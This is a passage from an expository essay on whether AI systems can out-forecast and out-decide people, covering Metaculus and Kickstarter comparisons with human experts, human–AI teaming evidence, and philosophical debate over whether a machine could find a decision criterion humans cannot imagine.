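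For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability). A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
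| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots would score roughly −20 if they gave a 57% probability to outcomes that happened and the Pros gave 70%. At −1.25, the bots would have given about 69%. The Pros were still ahead in the spring, but 99 questions are too few to rule out luck.

Other results from the same tournament are more favourable to people. Metaculus reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, although many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot, but the Pros could read each other's forecasts, so each of them benefited from the group.

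In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models using a standard prompt would outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Specialised systems, which add research tools and combine several models, are ahead of that schedule.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions, open to both people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's July blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in spring 2026 and a bot came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won it on 5 September against hundreds of entrants, and that other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars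 on computing and data.

Winning the Cup is weaker evidence than the spring comparison with the Pros. With about fifty questions, luck matters a lot, and the more bots that enter, the more likely one is to get lucky. The human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. The Cup also rewards those who are closest to the right answer for longest, which favours bots because they can check the news all night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares recent Cup results to exhibition matches. Still, three bots in the top five would be surprising if bots were much worse than people.

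The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone could know. Near-parity would fit their prediction, but it would also occur if AI were passing the human level on its way to something much better. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, who usually disagrees with the pair, thinks another year or two of results should settle the question. So far, neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus shows AI well above the best human teams.

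### Choosing and betting

Decision-makers have to act on probabilities, not just report them as forecasters do. Poker was an early test of how well AI makes decisions when some information is hidden. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Players can't see each other's cards and have to guess when an opponent is bluffing. But they know the deck, the rules and what counts as winning, so poker doesn't involve the kind of deep uncertainty a government faces over geoengineering.

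Csaszar and colleagues, whose paper is still a draft, had people and language models rank 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. All of them read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and made their predictions over three days in the autumn of 2025, before the results were known. Each of 19 models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers spread the same comparisons across 346 managers, who made three each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without software.

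The researchers then measured how well each ranking correlated with the money the projects raised, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no better than chance.

| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |

The gap between the best model and the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the best model and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and luck probably raised the top score among 19 models more than the top score among three investors. But several GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on one lucky ranking. Claude models, which do well on most general tests, came near the bottom of the AI systems, so a company could not assume that whichever model it already uses would judge ventures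 well.

The study's task was also simpler than an investor's. An investor would normally see more than a written summary and would have to find the projects herself. The study also treated the project that raised the most money as the best, though it may not be the one that makes the best product or pays its backers back.

Language models have also outperformed people at choosing strategies in business simulations, according to work by Allen and McDonald (2026) that Csaszar and colleagues discuss. The payoffs in these simulations are fixed in advance, as in poker.

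Betting involves real money and choices about how much to risk. One of the developers behind the company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. FutureSearch, a competitor, had made 6% on $100,000 since June. The Preseen developer's result may not be typical, since it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and people hear about the bots that won. It also may not show better judgement about any single event, because AI can search hundreds of markets a week for small errors, while a person might need hours for each. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat the return because his AI had already taken the easy money.

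Speed and cost could matter even if AI never becomes more accurate than superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A ministry that could afford ten human forecasts could buy thousands of AI forecasts instead, and could check every assumption in a plan. This would help the ministry apply a criterion it already accepts, if officials used the answers.

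Policy decisions themselves are much harder to score. When a government decides whether to launch a geoengineering programme, nobody can observe what the other choice would have led to.

### People working with AI

The evidence is mixed on whether people and AI together do better than either alone. In the Kickstarter study, neither teams of people and AI nor pooled rankings did better than the best model alone. Csaszar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models led people to consider a wider range of things but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

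In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as those without it, roughly 75%, while GPT-4 on its own scored about 90%. The trial shows that people can have good advice available and make little use of it. It doesn't show that GPT-4 would be the better doctor, because written cases leave out examining the patient and deciding what to ask.

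Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to worsen the results when the AI was better. If that holds generally, human involvement should become less valuable in any field where AI overtakes people, as it did in chess.

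This also complicates the forecasting results. Many good forecasters now use AI for research, and one who works for the start-up Mantic treats his firm's system as another professional on the team. So some of the "human" entrants in a 2026 tournament are people with AI tools, and the bots are performing about as well as they are. Barak and Edelman were interested in this comparison between AI and people with AI tools, and it looks about even on questions that resolve in a few months.

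### Conditional and long-range questions

A government considering geoengineering would need to compare the chance of the monsoon failing if it launches the programme with the chance if it waits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier and that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The researchers thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts, and they are preparing a better test.

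Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead the government. Suppose governments tend to launch such programmes when the climate is already deteriorating. Failed monsoons would then be more common after a launch even if the particles did no harm. The government wants a causal forecast, which compares launching and waiting with everything else held equal. An AI system could work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no background conditions, which would be unreasonable to ask of a person. Nobody has shown how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing it in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

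Long-range forecasts are harder still to check. Astral Codex Ten gives three estimates of the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040: 7% and 8.8% from two AI systems, and 5–10% from a human superforecaster. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know for years. The same two systems put the chance of a verified US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, did not accept these estimates because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. His objection may be sound or it may be an excuse, and a government whose advisers disagree about it could not tell which from a record on short-range questions.

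Good forecasters, both human and machine, have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress, including the chance of AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics this year. The usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly seems to work badly when the past is a poor guide. Some experts think this is just one large correlated error and expect it to even out. If they are wrong, the same weakness could affect forecasts about any new technology, including geoengineering.

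Forecasting tests also begin after someone has written the question. Pilditch makes a similar point about laboratory studies of human reasoning, which set a goal and limit the relevant information in advance. A Metaculus question already lists the possible outcomes, so it has no equivalent of the "??" column in the geoengineering table. Good Judgment says that in its trials AI wrote ambiguous questions and assumed that data existed when it did not. A co-founder of Mantic says, in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter, and an independent test of whether people or AI are better at noticing the right questions would be more useful than another leaderboard.

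### Consistent choices

Researchers can test some aspects of choice without waiting for outcomes, by checking whether a decision-maker's choices are consistent. Suppose someone has $100 to spend on two kinds of ticket. One costs $1 and pays out if a coin lands heads, and the other costs $2 and pays the same amount if it lands tails. She buys 20 heads tickets and 40 tails tickets. The prices then swap, and she buys 40 heads tickets and 20 tails tickets. Each time, she could have bought the other combination and kept $20, so no stable set of preferences explains both choices.

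*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on budget problems, including choices under risk. The model's choices were more consistent than those of the human subjects, though their consistency depended on how the researchers worded the problem. GPT-3.5 is old by now. Sensitivity to wording is a weakness in an adviser, since a minister could get a different recommendation by rephrasing her question.

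Passing such a test does little to show which decision rule is right, because rules that lead to completely different choices can all be perfectly consistent. For example, a maximin chooser would buy equal numbers of both tickets, whatever the prices, while someone who maximises expected winnings on a fair coin would spend everything on the cheaper ticket.

Testing judgement under ambiguity with Ellsberg's urn has the same limitation. Researchers could record whether a model makes the common human choices or obeys Savage's axioms. They would preferably use a new version of the puzzle, since a model will have been trained on many textbooks that contain the original. But they could not mark either answer correct without taking a side in the dispute between Ellsberg and Savage.

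The same goes for the narrowed geoengineering problem, where the chance that the rains hold is between 0.6 and 0.7. A tournament could reward the best estimate of that range, but its organisers would have to choose between the cautious rule and the midpoint rule before the contest began in order to reward the right decision.

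## What a decision criterion that humans cannot yet imagine would be

Perhaps neither the cautious rule nor the midpoint rule is right, and the right rule is one that humans cannot yet imagine. That could mean any of three things:

- Nobody has thought of the criterion yet, though people might do so in time.
- People could follow the criterion if a machine explained it, but they would not find it on their own.
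- No human could ever understand the criterion, however good the explanation.

The first, modest claim is that a machine might well find a new decision criterion a few years before a human would have. Every criterion in use today was once unknown, and it would be strange if there were no more to find.

The second claim relies on the fact that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly needed three years of Sundays to find the factors, but anyone can check the multiplication by hand in an hour.

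Taken literally, though, "could not find" is too strong. If people can follow a criterion, someone can write it down. Suppose it fits on a page of 2,000 characters in an alphabet of 30. There are about 10^2954 such pages, and someone who read them all would reach the right one. So the second claim has to mean that people would not find the criterion in any realistic time, and whether that is true depends on how long they have and what tools they use.

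The third claim is the hardest to test. If a machine produced a criterion that nobody could understand, people would struggle to tell it apart from a mistake or a simple idea badly explained.

People can also easily mistake the first situation for the third. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* points out that culture and history may restrict the concepts available to people, on top of any limits of the mind itself. A 13th-century merchant had the mental capacity to compare the expected values of two voyages, but he could not have done so because nobody developed a mathematical theory of probability until the 17th century.

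### Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, and armadillos to arithmetic. McGinn sees no reason to expect that humans can understand everything.

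He does not treat this possibility as evidence. He says a long history of failure is suggestive, but the solution could still come soon, so he gives a specific argument about consciousness. People learn about their own experiences by introspection and about the brain by perception, and he thinks neither could ever reveal what connects the two.

That argument doesn't apply to decision theory, which has no similar gap between two ways of knowing. McGinn also finds the mind–body problem hard even to state, whereas decision theorists can state their problem in a small table and prove which conditions conflict. This is some evidence that the answer is not beyond their understanding.

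A machine could help only if the closure were what McGinn calls relative, meaning that some minds can solve the problem and others can't. He adds that much greater general intelligence would not be enough if the mind still formed its concepts in the same way. Anyone who relies on his argument would need to show that the machine forms concepts differently from people, and it isn't obvious that a system that learned most of its concepts from human writing does.

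A puzzle can also persist because it has no answer. In the same paper, McGinn says that the concept of free will is incoherent, so no unknown fact would make sense of it. He later listed free will among the problems that have answers humans can't reach. If he could place the same puzzle in both categories, it will be hard to tell which one decision criteria belong to.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses having a true theory with understanding it intuitively. For example, physicists use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately, although nobody can picture a particle in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn shows at most that people will never find the true theory of consciousness intuitive, and that people could still discover and use it.

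This splits the third claim in two. People might be able to state a new criterion and apply it without seeing why it is right, or they might be unable to state it at all. The first possibility is more plausible, but it would be more troubling for a decision criterion than for a theory in physics. Physicists can accept superposition because experiments support the equations. If a formula implied that the government should launch its geoengineering programme and nobody could see why, no experiment would show that the formula was the right way to choose.

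### Paramecia, ants and air conditioners

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022) distinguishes what people cannot know from what they cannot conceive. Nobody will ever know how many cells were in a particular dinosaur that lived where his house now stands, but everyone understands the question. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't even conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality requires equally basic ideas that humans can never have.

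One of Wolpert's reasons for suspecting so is that billions of other species have all lacked some ability needed to understand physical reality, so humans probably lack one too. He has in mind something like Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* cases without an exception, the rule gives the next case a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being the same. With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude. No other species has built a telescope, so the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans haven't built one.

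A better argument starts from the form of human mathematics. Every proof, like every spoken sentence, is a finite string of symbols. Wolpert finds it suspicious that reality should happen to fit a format people developed for talking to one another. The same reasoning would imply that ants' scent trails can express everything worth expressing.

Even if that is right, it gives machines no advantage. Everything an ordinary computer stores or prints is also a finite string, so an AI running on one would have the same limit. Wolpert mentions hypothetical computers that would escape this limit. He also predicts that AI systems making automated contracts with one another will soon create problems that humans cannot solve even in theory. But he bases this on results about what no program can compute in general, and those apply to the AI systems too.

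Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a less extreme gap between minds. An AI is cognitively uncontainable in some field if it can do things there that people did not think of. It is strongly uncontainable if people don't know all the rules of the field and might not recognise its solution even if they saw it in advance. Arbital compares these people to someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. This can happen only in a rich field, where more thinking keeps producing better solutions, and not in a simple game like noughts and crosses.

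An 11th-century reader who built an air conditioner from a blueprint would recognise that it worked as soon as the room got cooler, because he already wanted a cool room, even if the method was unfamiliar. A new decision criterion would change the standard for judging success, so there might be no comparable result to show people that it worked.

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines people whose purpose is to serve ants. In one story, the people get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them there. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them. In another story, a Council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light, to watch other colonies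 develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, since ants that understood it would no longer be the same ants.

The Council's difficulty is a problem for the third claim. A better criterion is supposed to leave people's values as they are. If people could understand neither the rule nor the options, the machine would have to decide what their values implied, much as the Council does for the ants. Its conclusions might be wise, but they would depend heavily on its judgement of what was good for people. So a rule could be right for the machine without being a better criterion for a human government.

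Conitzer assumes that AI will be to humans as humans are to ants, and explores what would follow. He doesn't claim that this is true, so his stories help explain the third claim but are not evidence for it.

### Deutsch's opposing argument

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that any other mind could. He starts from the fact that a general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough memory and time. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the steps of any program too. Deutsch concludes that more advanced minds could differ from human ones only in memory and speed, and that people can make up the difference with technology. He compares believing that some explanations are forever beyond humans to believing in the supernatural.

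Memory and speed can still matter a lot. Suppose the shortest justification for a new criterion had a billion steps. Someone who checked one step per second for eight hours a day would need 95 years. She would also forget most of it, and Wolpert notes that people can hold only about seven items in working memory. A thousand people could divide the work and finish in five weeks, but none of them would have followed the whole argument.

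Mathematicians already accept something similar. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases and proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Few people doubt the result, although nobody keeps all those cases in mind.

Much of the disagreement with Deutsch is about whether carrying out a line of reasoning counts as understanding it. A clerk could carry out every step of a chess program by hand without learning anything about chess. The universality of computers shows that people could carry out a more advanced mind's reasoning, but showing that they would understand it takes a further argument.

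The criteria people have found so far are short, which counts in Deutsch's favour. "Maximise expected value" fits on one line, even though applying it may take a supercomputer. If the next criterion is also short, limits of memory and time will make it hard to apply rather than hard to understand. A billion-step justification with no shorter version would be very unlike anything in decision theory today.

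Conitzer does not see how anyone could be confident of a similar view, that humans can learn everything important. He points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century. Vlerick and Boudry would answer that this is a limit on intuition, not knowledge.

They may also disagree about who counts as human. Conitzer assumes that people's brains stay roughly as they are, while Deutsch includes whatever memory and speed people can add. Conitzer's assumption is more useful for a minister who has to decide this year. Conitzer also describes an intermediate case, close to the second claim, in which AI understands every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study, or as a few generations could together. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help.

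### Forms a new criterion could take

Past inventions give some idea how a new criterion might differ from existing ones. Daniel Bernoulli changed the measure of value in 1738. He considered a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 ducat if the first heads comes on the first toss, 2 ducats if it comes on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even 20 ducats to play.

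Bernoulli proposed averaging the usefulness of the money instead of the amount, and suggested that usefulness grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth. On that basis the game is worth 2 ducats to someone with no other money, and about 4 to someone with 100. Bernoulli and the mathematician Gabriel Cramer, who had suggested a similar solution ten years earlier, reached the idea independently, so it was clearly within human reach.

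Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives a decision-maker's probabilities from her preferences, also built on earlier work by Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and others.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler rejected an axiom of standard expected utility theory. The axiom implies that someone who is indifferent between two bets should also be indifferent between either bet and a coin toss to decide which one she gets. Ellsberg's urn shows why she might prefer the coin toss. If she bets $100 on black, or on yellow, her expected winnings could be as low as $0, because there may be no balls of that colour. If she tosses a coin to choose between black and yellow, her expected winnings are about $33 whatever the urn contains.

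Gilboa and Schmeidler allowed her to prefer the coin toss. They kept a weaker condition that covers only mixtures with a guaranteed outcome. They proved that anyone who meets their axioms acts as if she had a set of probability functions and judged each option by its lowest expected value across that set. This is the cautious rule from the geoengineering example, and it is called maxmin expected utility. Versions of it had existed for decades, but Gilboa and Schmeidler added a precise account of what a decider accepts by following it. A new contribution may therefore be a new argument for an existing rule.

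**Representing beliefs differently.** An ideally coherent decider in Savage's theory knows every logical consequence of what she believes, so she must be certain whether the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, although nobody could calculate it. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a theory for reasoners who don't know such things yet. It treats their beliefs as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. The prices are reasonable if no efficient trading program could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

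If no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of a bet that a digit is 7 should settle near 10%. The paper's method is far too slow to use, but it extends probability to a kind of uncertainty that Savage's theory leaves out. A similar advance for possibilities that nobody has described would help with the "??" column.

**Changing the question.** A decider could choose a policy in advance instead of choosing each act when the time comes. Take the agent that could win $110 or lose $100 on a fair coin, and would pay a dollar to avoid hearing its friend's hint. Before the friend speaks, it can compare four policies:

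| Policy | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| Always accept the bet | $5 |
| Always refuse | $0 |
| Accept only if the friend says "match" | −$18.50 |
| Accept only if the friend says "differ" | −$18.50 |

The agent should commit to accepting the bet whatever the friend says, and the hint then does no harm. But after hearing the hint, the agent has to go through with a bet whose lowest expected value has become −$37. People who think it should reconsider at that point will not accept the policy as a solution.

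A machine might prove that no clear criterion exists. Milnor and Gustafsson have already proved that no rule meets certain lists of conditions, and a machine might prove the same for a list of conditions that nobody is willing to give up. In the narrowed geoengineering problem, this could mean that only the government's own attitude to caution can settle the choice. That would be a discovery, though a disappointing one for people hoping for a clear rule.

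### From "possible" to "likely"

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence despite the limits to prediction. But he defines intelligence as the ability to predict which actions best serve one's goals, so his conclusion is about forming better beliefs and applying a decision criterion better. It leaves open whether a better criterion exists.

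Sotala's review of human expertise also cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions in which experts perform well with those in which they perform badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges are in the first group, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts are in the second. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. Decision theorists can check their proofs, but they get no feedback on whether a criterion is right, so human judgement about criteria could be poor. But a machine would lack the same feedback, so poor human judgement is not much of a reason to expect a machine to do better.

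A machine is fairly likely to produce a new decision criterion, but the historical record gives much less reason to expect one that nearly everyone accepts. People have kept producing new criteria and new arguments for old ones, and a machine that can do original mathematics could plausibly do the same. But none of these inventions ended the dispute over which criterion to use. Ellsberg published his urn problem seven years after Savage's theorem, and people still disagree about whether the kind of caution in Gilboa and Schmeidler's criterion is rational.

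The second claim is plausible, mainly because finding something is often harder than checking it, but no past criterion is a clear example. The third claim rests almost entirely on analogies with simpler animals, which, unlike humans, cannot read, write or use a computer.

### What would count against the claim

The claim that AI will find a clear rule cannot be falsified without a deadline and a definition of "clear". A testable version might be that by 2036 an AI system will propose a criterion that differs from every published one and give a clear reason for choosing between the cautious rule and the midpoint rule. The reason would count as clear only if it persuaded most of a panel of specialists who began evenly divided between the two rules.

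To test the second claim, a laboratory could keep a machine's new criterion secret for five years while several research teams worked on the same problem. If any team found it, the claim would be false for that criterion. Independent discoveries like Bernoulli's and Cramer's provide the same kind of evidence without requiring secrecy.

The third claim is much harder to test. Wolpert worries that his own question resembles a conspiracy theory, because nobody can prove that inconceivable things don't exist, just as nobody can prove that ghosts don't. One of his suggestions is to wait for more capable biological or artificial successors, which he expects within 50 to 100 years, and ask them whether such things exist. If they said yes, people would still have to decide whether to believe them.

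A decision criterion is easier to investigate than Wolpert's question because it has to rank options or permit some of them, however strange the reasoning behind it. Suppose a machine's verdicts on 10,000 small problems like Milnor's table came with the claim that no human could understand the rule behind them. People could look for a short rule that produced the same verdicts. If they found one, and it also matched the machine's verdicts on the next 10,000 problems, they would have strong evidence against the claim. If they kept failing, the claim would become more credible, though someone might still succeed later. The test would work only for options that people can describe, which excludes the kind that most concerns Conitzer.

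## The analogy with relativity and quantum mechanics

Relativity and quantum mechanics are the standard examples of ideas that people could not imagine until somebody had them. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes both as unthinkable for physicists trained in Newtonian mechanics, and argues that AI will have to make similar leaps to do groundbreaking science. The hope for a new decision criterion relies on the same two examples, and how much they support it depends on what physicists did to develop the two theories.

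### Special relativity

In the late 19th century, physicists thought light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, much as sound is a wave in air. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 km per second, so it should have been moving through the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light out and back along two perpendicular paths to look for an effect of this motion on the light's travel time.

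Suppose a rower who does 5 km/h in still water has to go 4 km and back on a river that flows at 3 km/h. Along the river, she does 2 km/h upstream and 8 km/h downstream, so the trip takes 2.5 hours. To go straight across and back, she has to point the boat partly upstream, which reduces her speed across the river to 4 km/h, so the trip takes 2 hours. By the same reasoning, light should have taken longer along the ether wind than across it, but Michelson and Morley found no detectable difference.

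The physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the idea of the ether and proposed that objects shrink in the direction they move through it. In the river example, shortening the course along the river from 4 km to 3.2 km makes both trips take 2 hours. The Earth would need to shrink by only about 6 cm.

In *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, Einstein (1905) started from two principles. The laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion, and light in empty space travels at the same speed however its source is moving. These principles seem to contradict each other, because someone who chases a beam of light ought to see it move away more slowly. Einstein argued that they conflict only if everyone shares a single time, which physicists had assumed without saying so.

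Einstein gave a rule for checking whether distant clocks agree. Two clocks agree if, by their readings, a flash of light takes as long to travel from the first to the second as it does to return. Suppose a rod flies past at 60% of the speed of light, and stationary observers measure it as 300,000 km long, the distance light travels in a second. The clocks at its two ends are set to match the stationary observers' own clocks. By those clocks, a flash sent from the rear of the rod takes 2.5 seconds to reach the front and 0.625 seconds to return. People riding on the rod apply the rule and conclude that the clocks disagree, while the stationary observers apply it and conclude that they agree. Neither group is mistaken, so whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the motion of the person measuring.

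Djajadikerta notes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first explained the known data about equally well. Janssen (2002), in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, gives a reason for preferring Einstein's. Lorentz in effect had to assume that the laws for light and the laws for matter shared a particular mathematical symmetry by unexplained coincidence. In Einstein's theory, they share this symmetry because it is a property of space and time.

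### Quantum theory

Quantum theory began with attempts to explain the glow of hot objects. Physicists studied an idealised version called black-body radiation, which is close to what comes out of a small hole in a hot oven. According to the physics of the time, every possible vibration of the light in the oven should have the same average energy. The frequencies have no upper limit, so the total energy should have been infinite. Real ovens give off a finite amount, and very little of it at high frequencies.

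In 1900 Max Planck found a formula that fitted the measurements. To derive it, he treated the energy of each vibration as a whole number of packets, with the size of a packet proportional to the frequency. If x is the size of a packet divided by the typical energy of heat at that temperature, then:

average energy ÷ the amount the old theory predicted = x / (eˣ − 1)

When x is 0.01, the packets are so small that they hardly matter, and the ratio is 99.5%. When x is 1, it is 58%. When x is 10, a vibration rarely has enough energy for even one packet, and the ratio is about 0.05%. The high frequencies therefore contribute almost nothing, and the total is finite.

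By the late 1920s, physicists had concluded that quantum theory predicts some outcomes only as probabilities. A photon that has passed through one polarising filter has a 50% chance of passing through a second filter at 45 degrees to the first, and a 75% chance if the angle is 30 degrees. Two identically prepared photons can behave differently. Einstein hoped that a deeper theory would restore certainty, but in 1964 John Bell proved that no theory can match all the predictions of quantum theory if hidden properties of the particles determine the outcomes and nothing influences them faster than light. Experiments have since agreed with quantum theory. In some versions of the theory, a hidden state fixes every outcome, but these versions don't let anyone better predict whether a photon will pass through the second filter.

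This limit is stricter than the one from chaos, where measuring the starting state more precisely always gives a slightly longer forecast. No measurement of the photon before it reaches the filter would improve on the 50%.

### The analogy as an argument

Applied to decision theory, the analogy goes roughly as follows:

1. Physicists had a framework that seemed compulsory.
2. It led to puzzles that they could not solve within it.
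3. Somebody dropped an assumption that others had barely noticed, and the puzzles went away.
4. Decision theory also has a framework that seems compulsory and puzzles that nobody has solved.
5. Therefore dropping a hidden assumption may solve them too.

The conclusion is only that this may happen, which is hard to dispute. People who use the analogy usually also want to conclude that it is likely, that the result would be a clear rule, and that a machine is better placed than people to find it.

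The history doesn't support the claim about machines, because people made both discoveries. Nor does it show that the ideas were beyond human imagination until a genius arrived. Editorial notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, in the Princeton edition of Einstein's papers, quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote before 1905 that we have no direct intuition of whether two events in different places are simultaneous, and who had already explained this in an 1898 article. Lorentz had also used a "local time" for moving objects as a mathematical aid, which Einstein reinterpreted as the time that moving clocks show. Kuhn argued that Planck did not at first believe that energy really came in packets, and that other physicists drew this conclusion from his work a few years later.

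Relativity may have been unimaginable in 1850, but by 1900 several people had most of the pieces. At most, relativity and quantum mechanics illustrate the claim that there are criteria nobody has thought of yet. Whether a machine could have made Einstein's step depends on how machines learn.

### Decision theory's anomalies

Decision theory does have persistent puzzles. One is Ellsberg's urn, where people prefer gambles with known odds. Two others arise even when the decision-maker knows all the probabilities.

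In May 1952, at a conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage over lunch to make two hypothetical choices between gambles. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) gives the best-known version. The prizes below are in millions of francs, and the gambles are set out as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
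| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of 500 million seems better than an 11% chance of 100 million. But these two preferences cannot both maximise expected utility. If u is the value the decider puts on each prize, then:

A over B requires 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

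D over C requires 0.11 × u(100) < 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reports that Savage's own answers at lunch violated the axiom he had come to Paris to present.

The other puzzle is Bernoulli's coin-tossing game, usually called the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every toss until the coin lands heads. Bernoulli averaged the usefulness of the money instead of the amount, and Cramér also considered a cap on how much money is worth having. If the first prize is 1 coin and any prize above about 17 million coins is worth no more than 17 million, the game is worth only 13 coins.

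In 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that Bernoulli's repair fails if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for the declining usefulness of money. The modern version of the paradox therefore offers prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility, which makes its expected utility infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* adds that if a decision-maker gives an action any chance above zero of leading to such a game, that action also has infinite expected utility. A government that gave both launching and waiting such a chance could not use expected utility to choose between them.

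The St Petersburg game is quite close to the black-body problem, because in both cases the accepted theory gives an infinite answer that seems absurd. Physicists could rule out the infinite answer by measuring the energy coming out of an oven, but no instrument measures what the game is worth. Some theorists avoid the infinity by arguing that a rational person's utilities must have an upper limit. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover defend the opposite view, that it is worth paying any finite amount to play.

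### Which assumption to drop

Decision theorists seem less committed to expected utility than physicists were to the ether. Lord Kelvin reportedly called the ether the only thing in physics we could be certain of, whereas economists and philosophers have argued over expected utility since the 1950s. They have also written down its axioms, so anyone who wants to drop one can see the options.

The better candidates for a hidden assumption are in the table itself. The table needs a complete list of states, which a government considering geoengineering doesn't have. Savage's theorem also requires the decider to have preferences about every combination of states and outcomes, including impossible ones. The government would have to rank an option that gives a cooler planet with normal harvests even if the particles disrupt the rains. Both requirements are suspicious, but theorists have already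 noticed them, and the "??" column is an attempt to do without a complete list of states.

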